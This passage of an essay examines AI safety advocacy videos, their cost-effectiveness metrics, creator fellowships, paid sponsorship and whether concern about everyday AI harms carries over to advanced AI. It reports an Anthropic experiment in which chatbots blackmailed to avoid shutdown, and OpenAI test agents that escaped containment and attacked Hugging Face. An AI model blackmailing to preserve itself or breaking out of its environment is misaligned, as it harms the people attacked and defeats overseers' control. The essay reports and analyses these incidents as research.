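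The comments partly support the critic. Viewers called the *AI 2027* video speculative and alarmist, objected to its picture of a race between America and China, and said that chatbots are only "prediction tools" that can't reach superintelligence. The "MechaHitler" video covered a real event, but viewers accused it of fear-mongering too, and some said it was too hard on Musk while others said it was too soft. Most viewers seem to have liked the first video, since 97.3% of those who rated it gave it a thumbs-up. But people who stop watching after two minutes rarely rate a video or explain why they left.

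Some commenters guessed that Floyd was AI-generated, because he seemed too perfect. That suspicion could hurt a channel that warns about AI, and a slightly rougher look might reduce it.

The team later decided that it had not been stating its main message directly enough. Its third video gives the full argument for worrying about loss of control, adapting the fictional scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to 80,000 Hours, the video includes people with a range of views on the book, among them Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the team tried harder to make the next steps clear. One viewer still thought the video was too technical for a general audience and asked whether anyone had tested the script with such an audience.

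#### What the watch hours leave out

80,000 Hours admits it doesn't have good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. It wants viewers to act on what they learn, but at the end of 2025 it was not sure what to ask them to do.

Even the watch-time figures are uncertain. One reader multiplied each video's length by the share watched and estimated that people watched *AI 2027* for about 10 minutes on average and "MechaHitler" for 13.5. Dividing watch hours by views gives 9.4 and 9.3 minutes, so it is unclear whether people watched "MechaHitler" for longer. By either estimate, the typical viewer left long before the end, where videos usually explain what to do.

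The team also guessed that an hour spent watching YouTube is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The *AI 2027* video cost $0.11 per hour watched, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between $0.33 and $33. The team thinks even $33 compares reasonably with its other programmes. But those programmes exist to help people into careers, and few viewers who came to be entertained will change careers.

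### Viewer minutes and their weights

In September 2025 two analysts tried to rank AI safety channels by what each dollar achieved, much as charity evaluators compare health programmes. They proposed this measure:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total number of minutes people spent watching. The other three are weights that the person doing the ranking chooses:

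- Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. The analysts suggested that most audiences would fall between 1 and 10.
- Qf, the fidelity of the message, is a comparison with the videos of Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. Someone who would swap two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles gives it 0.5.
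- Qm, the alignment of the message, runs from −1, for the opposite of what the evaluator wants people to hear, to 1, for exactly what they want.

For the *AI 2027* video, the published totals imply a length of about 32.5 minutes:

8.9 million × 32.5 × 0.29 ≈ 84 million viewer minutes

At a cost of $160,000, the video got about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar. The analysts compared this with a 30-second Super Bowl advert, which costs about $8 million to show to 120 million Americans, or 7.5 minutes per dollar before production costs.

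The result depends heavily on the weights. The analysts gave AI in Context 0.5 for fidelity. Suppose an evaluator accepts that score, considers the message exactly right (an alignment score of 1), and gives the audience a 4, as the analysts did for viewers of the animation channel Rational Animations. The total is 84 million × 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 168 million, or 1,050 per dollar. An evaluator who counts every viewer equally and gives alignment only 0.5 because the scenario's dates are speculative gets 21 million, or about 130 per dollar. A third evaluator, who agrees with the first except in thinking the audience is as promising as Miles's, which the analysts scored at 12, gets 3,150 per dollar.

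The audience weight is biased towards the AI safety community and its potential recruits. The analysts surveyed roughly 50 people, mostly at San Francisco Bay Area venues popular with that community, and gave Miles's viewers a high score because everyone mentioned him and several people had entered the field after watching him. This makes sense for a funder who wants to recruit researchers. But it points a campaign that wants to shift public concern towards the wrong channels, because a lorry driver's vote counts as much as a computer scientist's.

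#### From 18 to 389 per dollar

A creator who posts interview clips on TikTok objected that the analysts' score for him, 18 per dollar, was far too low. He calculated 389 per dollar, using his actual watch time and counting only the $8,000 cost of four weeks' work.

The creator called both numbers quality-adjusted, but they fit the published data only as plain viewer minutes, so neither depends on the weights. The analysts had estimated his watch time from views and typical clip lengths, and got about a tenth of the true figure. They also insisted on counting the weeks he had worked without pay, since relying on free labour doesn't make a project cheaper. With his watch time and their preferred cost, the figure was 160.

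The weights caused a separate disagreement on top of that one:

| Calculation | Result per dollar |
|---|---|
| Analysts' estimate of watch time and cost | 18 |
| Creator's watch time, with four weeks' cost | 389 |
| Creator's watch time, with all 13 weeks' cost | 160 |
| The same, with the analysts' combined weight of 0.1 | 16 |
| The same, with the creator's first combined weight of 2 | 320 |
| The same, with his revised weight of 1 | 160 |

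The creator halved his fidelity weight after somebody questioned whether anything on TikTok could score 0.9, given how people scroll. He had defended the number by citing his most popular clip, which 15.5% of 1.4 million viewers watched to the end and which brought him 11,000 followers. These figures are respectable for a clip of several minutes, but they don't measure what the viewers understood. Two informed people with the same data could still disagree by a factor of ten or twenty.

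The formula also treats every minute as equally valuable. A critic argued that a person's first minute on the subject probably matters more than their hundredth, and said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. One of the analysts replied that hardly anybody acts on a one-minute clip. Counting views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar reverses the ranking, with the TikTok clips first at 217 and AI in Context at 36.

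Counting the actions viewers take would settle some of this. The small channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a tool from the British campaign group ControlAI, and repeated this simple request throughout. With 80,000 views or fewer, the video led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A much more polished collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails. Siliconversations' viewers may already have been worried about AI, so the video may have given them something to do without making them more concerned.

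### Programmes that train creators

Two residential programmes in 2026 tried to find new presenters. The Frame Fellowship ran in San Francisco from January to March and took 11 people from more than 150 applicants. plzdontkillus (PDKU) brought nearly 60 people to Berkeley for July, including many who had never made videos. Both looked beyond the usual AI safety writers, but they gave creators very different instructions.

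#### Frame

Frame's fellows included former climate activists and someone who had previously made videos about romance novels. At least 60% of what they posted during the eight-week fellowship had to be about AI's impact on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the closing event, where speakers gave advice.

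Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, told the fellows to drop the field's vocabulary, because nobody outside it knows what "recursive self-improvement" means. He talks to strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and finds that saying "I think we might all die" makes them want to hear more. Online viewers can leave more easily than a stranger in a taxi, though, so the line may not hold their attention as well.

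Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said it flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and then reached 10 million views. The video was the same, so the new title probably had a large effect, though YouTube can also start recommending an old video for other reasons.

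The murder title also leaves out the conditions of the experiment. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造AI焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who pays for anxiety about AI, describes them. Two models resorted to blackmail 96% of the time in a scenario where the researchers had closed off almost every legitimate alternative. With no threat of shutdown and no conflict over goals, no model did, and Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use.

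Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly covers AI through work and jobs rather than leading with catastrophe. She posts as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women. She thinks many people are starting to feel AI's effects in ways the San Francisco crowd doesn't see.

The fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. After the programme, 60% of them received funding or contracts, some of it from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. So the programme succeeded in producing people who make videos about AI.

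#### plzdontkillus

PDKU required its fellows to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. The videos could be about anything that wasn't cruel or carelessly wrong. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers worked hard to persuade people that they didn't have to mention AI, although MIRI partly funded the programme. Keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI, said, "And we're like, no, no, do silly things!"

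The organisers think content shouldn't look like AI safety content, because viewers find the usual kind off-putting and because a creator's influence comes from followers who like them for something else. Tyler Alterman, a fellow who used to work in effective altruism, thought that if the singer Ariana Grande joined the programme and started posting about AI, it would be jarring and would alienate her fans. The hope is that creators build an audience around fashion or jokes and raise the subject later, if they come to care about it.

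Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and used to post mainly about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. Her followers would probably never have clicked on a video by MIRI.

But most fellows didn't go viral, and the most viewed video was about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. One of the most successful AI videos, with more than 6 million views, debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. Correcting false claims is a public service, but it would tend to lower concern, at least about that harm. The organisers had not yet done a full evaluation when Transformer's article came out. They said they hoped to get more views per dollar than they would have from advertising.

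The plan also depends on followers trusting creators to give their own opinions. The organisers want a network of successful creators whom they can "call on" when needed. A fan who learns that a favourite comedian lived rent-free for a month at the expense of people who fear extinction from AI may see the comedian's later video about AI differently, even if it is sincere. Creators could easily avoid this by mentioning the fellowship in the video.

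PDKU's mentors doubted that fun was enough. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, said that the people who warn about AI are also its heaviest users, which makes the public distrust them. CJ also thinks that without a moral argument, such as one about billionaires for the left or about family for the right, the programme will only reach people who already agree with its founders. Fernandez, one of the two main organisers, said he would encourage videos arguing against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one.

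#### Reach against accuracy

Ronny Fernandez set out his doubts before the programme in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (2026). In his view, past a certain point a creator has to give up some intellectual honesty to gain reach, or some reach to gain intellectual honesty. He thinks most existing AI safety videos, including Miles's, reach much the same young, technical, mostly male audience, so it is worth giving up some care to reach other people.

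It seems acceptable to him if an attractive person gets viewers to listen to an argument, but it "seems sad" if viewers believe the argument because the person is attractive. In practice, a creator can't easily get the attention without the unearned belief, because viewers drawn in by the creator's looks still see them while judging the argument. Any presenter could use this distinction, but it is more useful for spotting bad reasons to choose a presenter than for making sure viewers believe the argument for good reasons.

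Fernandez worries that selecting people who go viral means selecting people who provoke outrage. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, he spent eight hours deciding whether to abandon the project. He went ahead, but he will not tolerate incitement to violence and will eventually disown creators who keep misleading people through negligence. He admits that the hard cases are those where someone misleads people about a complicated question but can't be shown to be wrong.

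### Paid messages from both sides

Advocates can also pay creators who already have an audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of Green's programme SciShow received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which also buys television adverts, has funded 30 video projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on such projects.

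The Protect What's Human campaign also recruits people who aren't professional creators. According to Huxiu, a public relations firm uses a campaign page to look for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. They submit a video that follows a set outline, revise it, and get paid within 10 to 15 working days, whatever their follower count. They may well believe what they say, but the campaign presents them as ordinary citizens speaking for themselves, so viewers would want to know that somebody else supplied the outline.

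Green's case shows that a paid messenger need not agree with the sponsor. He said he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us" but takes the other views seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of them. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype. The blog fromjason.xyz still attacks his videos for repeating a message that, in the blogger's view, lobbying groups spread so that a few billionaires can control AI. The videos it criticizes include a long one about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Green says his interview with one of the book's authors was unsponsored. So a creator who takes money for one video may face suspicion over unpaid ones too.

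#### Sabine Hossenfelder's refusal

On 5 September 2026 the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill everyone. According to Huxiu, the offer came from a lobbying agency that would not name its client. The agency had written the script, including the papers to cite, the warnings to repeat and how frightened she should look. She turned down the offer, and added that people also pay for optimistic videos about AI and that creators disclose very few of these deals.

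Only Hossenfelder's account supports the story, and because the client is unknown, nobody can say whether it was an established safety group, a company or somebody hoping to embarrass the movement. It still clearly shows the difference between ordinary and bad sponsorship. An ordinary sponsor pays a creator to draw attention to a subject and leaves the conclusion to them, while one who specifies the conclusion and the facial expression exploits the audience's trust in the creator's judgement.

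#### Build American AI

Industry supporters have much more money. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political action committees backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. That October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot, Build American AI, would run adverts supporting federal rather than state rules on AI. OpenAI has said it has no organisational ties to the network and has given it no company money.

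IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED magazine's investigation into Build American AI's campaign. In the first phase, creators praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, agencies offered thousands of dollars per video for warnings that China's progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. Suggested scripts had creators make these points while cooking or looking after children. Some posts were labelled as adverts but didn't make clear who was paying. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

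Like PDKU, the industry campaign put a political subject inside content that people watch for other reasons, but it went much further by paying per video and supplying the lines.

Other campaigns are harder to see. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) traced the tracking links in thousands of posts to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators when followers click or sign up. The investigation found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns involving more than 80 accounts on X. Most attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported selling Nvidia chips to China, and others attacked regulation. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

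Most of these posts carried no label, but one had a label naming Build American AI. The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but they don't prove who paid for the other posts or that every account received money. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct, so it had a reason to look harder at one side. Its method would work equally well on links from safety groups.

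### What sponsorship does to trust

Most research on disclosure comes from advertising and suggests that labels work only when people notice them. In a 2016 experiment, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article designed to look like news. Fewer than 8% recognised it as an advert, and those who did tended to think less of it. A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure generally makes people more aware that somebody is trying to persuade them, more resistant, and less trusting of the source.

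Sponsorship labels mainly reduce trust in messengers who seem independent. Sophie Boerman and colleagues (2017) varied whether a Facebook post came from a celebrity or a brand, and whether it carried a sponsorship label. The label made people more likely to see the celebrity's post as advertising, and those who did tended to distrust it and be less willing to share it. The label had no such effect on the brand's post, presumably because people already knew that a brand wanted to sell them something. By analogy, ControlAI loses little trust by putting its name on its own videos, while Green, by accepting a sponsor, risks some of the credibility that ControlAI is paying for.

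These studies are about products, and viewers may judge a warning about AI differently. A nonprofit that wants stricter laws doesn't profit from them the way a shoe company profits from sales, although many viewers will suspect that it does. Researchers could test this by showing people the same video by a creator with no label, with "paid for by an AI safety group", and with "paid for by an AI company", and measuring concern as well as trust. A fourth version could add that the creator had full control of the script.

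It would also need a follow-up several weeks later. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles attributed to either a trusted or an untrusted source. The articles attributed to trusted sources changed far more opinions at first. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the claims but no longer connected them with the source. Later research found this delayed effect mainly when people learned about the source after hearing a strong message. A sponsor's name at the end of a video may therefore protect viewers less than one at the beginning, and an undisclosed campaign may keep some of its effect even after a journalist exposes it.

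The source of a message doesn't always matter much, as Brodeur and colleagues found when they compared a scientist with a news article. But both are fairly respectable sources, and an influencer reading a script may not be.

#### Insiders

People tend to trust a speaker who argues against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal who argued that the courts should have more power was persuasive, while one who argued for less power was not. An employee who resigns from an AI company to warn about its products has the same advantage.

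Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the largest recent example. His post on X drew more than 170 million views, about 19 times as many as the *AI 2027* video had by the end of 2025. According to Huxiu, he left two months before he would have received his first share options. He then lost some of the credibility this gave him. The news site Pirate Wires found that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been helping to arrange his interviews, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. When asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties, he had answered "Not at all".

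The investigation didn't dispute Coxon's claims about AI, and whistleblowers often need help with the press. Elon Musk had already suggested that the affair was a setup, so the denial gave sceptics a reason to discuss Coxon instead of his warning. Saying "a PR firm is helping me handle the calls" would have done him little harm.

An insider can reach an enormous audience without telling people what to do. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, wrote two days after the post that it failed to answer the most essential question of what the public was supposed to do.

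## Whether concern about everyday harms carries over to advanced AI

Jacob Coxon warned about superintelligence directly. Other advocates share his worry but start with jobs or children, because those themes seem to move more people. They are counting on concern about everyday harms to turn into either concern about advanced AI or support for rules that cover it. A mother who is angry about chatbots might come to worry that people will lose control of AI, or she might never think about that and still help pass a law that makes it less likely.

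### The argument for carry-over

Trippenbach and colleagues make the case mostly through the law:

1. Stories about harms that people can already see make AI more salient.
2. When many groups complain about AI, each for its own reasons, politicians have an incentive to act. The paper calls this "policy demand".
3. The rules that politicians then pass, such as testing, audits and liability, also reduce catastrophic risks.

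People who think concern about everyday harms can carry over to advanced AI use environmental policy as their model. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate issues until campaigners and politicians grouped them as "the environment", which has remained a political issue ever since. Their example for AI is suicides linked to chatbots. To prevent more, legislators could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect employees who speak up. Officials would learn how to examine AI systems and could then look for other dangers.

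Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect concern about everyday harms to carry over to advanced AI by itself. They call the environmental comparison a heuristic and not a prediction, and they consider campaigns on everyday harms necessary but not sufficient.

### From everyday harms to salience

Data centres are the best evidence that an everyday harm can make people act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centre projects, and the number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. One petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. By comparison, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest up to then, in London in February 2026.

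But these campaigners mostly object to their bills, the noise and the loss of the landscape, as the post acknowledges. They have drawn attention to data centres, which doesn't necessarily make people think about AI. If a company gives up on one town and builds in another, the first town has won, but the company can still train the same model.

The post also gives scores from the British trial in which extinction did least to make people willing to act. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the best theme, and that 14 doesn't mean 14% of people were willing to act. Jobs did much worse here than in the American MaxDiff ranking.

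By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is an encouraging sign that concern about everyday harms carries over, because the petition was about AI regulation in general and not about water or wages. But the figure combines all participants, so it can't show which harms led people to sign.

### From salience to rules

Most Americans support the kind of rules that would apply to advanced AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July poll of 1,690 adults. In that poll, 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted independent reviews before those systems go into use. 80% supported giving the federal government power to block a risky system.

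So advocates need salience to make politicians act on support that already exists, not to create support. Trippenbach and colleagues expect technology companies to win when the public doesn't rank the issue highly, citing research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome in such cases.

Public concern about AI gives politicians a reason to act, but the particular harm people worry about affects what politicians do. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a left-wing Democrat in the House of Representatives, told Transformer (*A secret AI framework won’t work*) that voters' main worry about AI was whether it would devastate their own or their children's economic future. He responded with a plan to keep Americans in work if AI replaces large numbers of jobs. The plan is a sensible response to that worry, but a company could build superintelligence without violating any part of it.

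Randomised experiments give another reason for doubt. The warnings about job losses and the texts about AI's energy use that Brodeur and colleagues tested changed people's worries or beliefs more than they changed support for government action.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy could fail if campaigns stall at age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which would "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity". Some of these restrictions are already appearing. Character.AI, the biggest platform for companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after a wave of lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed banning such chatbots for minors. These measures may well protect children, but a company can check a user's age without anyone learning how to examine a model, and many of the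 parents who campaigned will reasonably feel that their work is done.

### What the rules would cover

Testing whether a chatbot harms teenagers is different work from testing whether a company could lose control of an AI system. Testers checking for harm to teenagers might pose as a distressed 15-year-old and read the chatbot's replies. Testers checking for loss of control would have to find out whether the system can deceive its operators or get around limits on its access, and they would have to do this before the company used the system internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems did so during a test, so a rule that applied only to released products would have come too late.

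Liability makes companies careful about harms they would have to pay for, but nobody could sue after human extinction. It would still discourage the smaller accidents that might come first. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection probably carry over best to advanced AI, because they don't require anyone to know beforehand which danger to look for.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell's father went public about the harmful material Instagram showed her before her death, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to it. The law that followed went far beyond her case, giving platforms duties to moderate content and verify ages and letting the regulator, Ofcom, extend its codes without new legislation. The government later extended the law to AI chatbots, after people used Grok to make intimate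 fake images. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament debated and rejected the idea.

The UK's Online Safety Act is a good example of one family's tragedy leading to a broad and durable system of oversight. But Parliament widened the Act from some online harms to others, which is a much smaller step than moving from concern about harmful messages to concern about an AI system that nobody can control. Reform UK also calls the Act censorship, so a child-safety law can add to the confusion over what "safety" means.

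State laws in the US are more direct evidence. In 2025 California passed SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a law on advanced AI that December. In July 2026 Illinois almost unanimously passed one that includes the country's first requirement for annual independent audits.

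California's two laws show that legislators who act on chatbots and children may still have time for catastrophic risks, but not that one led to the other. SB 53, a separate law, addressed catastrophe by name, which suggests that a legislature may act on the subject when somebody raises it directly. That weakens the claim that campaigns on everyday harms are necessary. The post itself calls it "unproven" that a narrow harm can lead to a broad system for governing advanced AI.

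### Whether the worry itself spreads

Worry about everyday harms doesn't seem to turn reliably into worry about losing control of AI, since the two had not risen together by late 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about particular harms, such as job losses and deepfakes, was growing while concern about losing control held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures conflict, perhaps because pollsters asked different questions, but neither shows a rise. Awareness of AI as an extinction threat did grow in 2026, which the Existential Risk Observatory attributes mainly to faster progress and real incidents.

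National trends have many causes, so experiments are a better guide. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes one that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics about the scale of the problem.

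Concern about AI risks rose after every story, and it rose more after those with a victim, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This doesn't establish that concern carries over to advanced AI, because readers who became more concerned about "AI risks" may have been thinking only of deepfakes. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in an imagined future instead of taken from the news. So a vivid story about a future disaster can be as compelling as stories about everyday harms, at least among people who have agreed to read it.

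Brodeur and colleagues found something closer to carry-over. Their negative texts about electricity use also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. But the question about humanity didn't mention loss of control, and many participants may have been thinking about the climate.

The FrameWorks definition of AI as a pattern-finding process without consciousness seemed to calm people's fears of a takeover, so an advocate's script that uses it to introduce biased software could make viewers less likely to extend their concern to advanced AI.

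### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

Researchers know more about the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised survey experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

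Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of comparisons, because some would otherwise look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
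|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
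| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results for immediate harms are rises, though only one is statistically clear. The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower. That drop narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. It therefore looks unlikely that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and any such effect is probably small.

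Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate harms, and less likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Advocates may therefore raise more concern about advanced AI by explaining how an existential catastrophe could happen than by describing how terrible it would be.

The participants rated each risk separately, so their worries didn't have to compete, but legislators' time and research budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument himself, has dropped both versions of it. In a comment quoted in *Worries About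 AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he points out that people working on catastrophic risks and people working on present harms have often benefited from each other since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

None of this shows whether headlines about everyday harms make people more or less worried about advanced AI. Hoes and Gilardi have the data to find out, because they asked a group that read only about immediate harms about existential risks too. A chart in their article shows that group's ratings from June beside the control group's, but the main text gives no estimate of the difference. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it in an afternoon. A reader who commented on the blog post noticed the same gap, and rightly saw no reason to assume that the effect works in both directions.

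### The Engagious dial tests

Researchers at Engagious expected that a script would earn enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risks if it first addressed people's present worries. They tested a whole script built this way in two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

In the July round, concern about everyday harms did not carry over to advanced AI. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

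Before the August round, the researchers replaced the three executives with a real event. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, in July roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

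The August script, which worked with men and women of both ideologies, had four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, loss of privacy |
| Emerging problems | The Hugging Face incident |
| Future problems | People causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, AI threatening people by itself |
| Remedies | Government testing, incident reports, a compulsory "kill switch", stricter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass safety laws, more local say over data centres |

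The July result counts against the simplest version of carry-over. People who were worried about the present-day problems in the script didn't believe its warning about the future until they heard that something similar had already happened.

In July, participants also supported all six remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a script may not need to mention catastrophe to build support for those rules. One possible reason to mention it anyway is that people who support testing only to protect children may not notice if the final law covers only children.

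Conservatives and liberals had different doubts about the remedies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

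These findings have serious limits, partly because the researchers changed several things at once between the rounds. Besides adding the incident, they acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction and replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing". The first line had failed because users didn't think AI was making *them* dumber, while the second scored much better, especially with liberals. Any of these changes could have made the script more persuasive. Dial-test groups are also usually small, and Engagious's summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores.

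It doesn't name a client either, so we don't know who commissioned the work. The summary labels one script "pro-safety" and a second, optimistic one "opposition", which suggests the client was on the safety side. Participants disbelieved many of the optimistic script's promises about health and the economy, but AI companies might have written a more convincing one.

A randomised survey experiment could separate these effects by showing each participant one of four versions of a script, with everyday harms, the Hugging Face incident, both or neither. If concern about everyday harms carries over to advanced AI, the version with both should raise concern about advanced AI more than the version with only the incident.

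Advocates should also describe the incident carefully. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS that the headlines about machines going rogue were the wrong story and distracted from the real problem. A presenter can avoid part of that dispute by saying that a company failed to contain its own test, which is accurate whether or not "rogue" is the right word and keeps the focus on the company's responsibility.

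### The honesty objection

Suppose a nonprofit makes a video about translators losing work to AI. Its staff care about translators, but they made the video because they fear human extinction and think jobs will hold viewers' attention. Even if every sentence in the video is true, viewers might feel cheated when they learn why it was made.

Some people would certainly mind if a movement used present harms only to draw them into worrying about extinction. One person who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks that extinction risk is massively overblown and the arguments for it are wrong. This commenter wouldn't join a movement devoted solely to extinction, but would join one that cared about the harms people can see now. Carry-over is supposed to win supporters like this one, who would have good reason to be angry on discovering the tactic.

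Advocates have raised the objection themselves. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a campaigner who wants to interest right-wingers in AI safety, argues that people should work on what they believe in "and do so honestly", without pretending to have another political identity. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers of plzdontkillus, gives a more general test, which is that he tries to argue only in ways he would accept from people on the wrong side of history. Someone who believed in a false danger could also use a popular worry to convince people of it, and Fernandez would presumably not accept that.

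One reply is that choosing what to mention first isn't lying. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may mention the cost of cigarettes before cancer without deceiving the patient, because both reasons are true and support the same advice. The comparison fails if the advice serves only the hidden reason. If a video about translators calls for a limit on the computing power companies use to train AI, its makers should explain why, because the limit might do little for translators. If they call for something that would help translators, such as a right to negotiate before an agency replaces their work, viewers get what they were led to expect.

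Another reply is to be open about the wider agenda. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends telling people what the movement wants and building coalitions around shared goals, even where the reasons differ. The reader who commented on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* suggests telling people that their own worry matters too, and that halting development would go a long way towards addressing it. This works best for advocates who favour a halt. Those who want only testing would have to explain how it would help someone worried about their job.

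Advocates who are open about their main concern may lose some viewers' attention, but they also protect themselves from being exposed later. Viewers can forgive a script that says, "I started with jobs because that's what most people ask me about, but I worry most about losing control of AI." They may be less forgiving if a journalist reveals this first.

### Leicht's case against a movement

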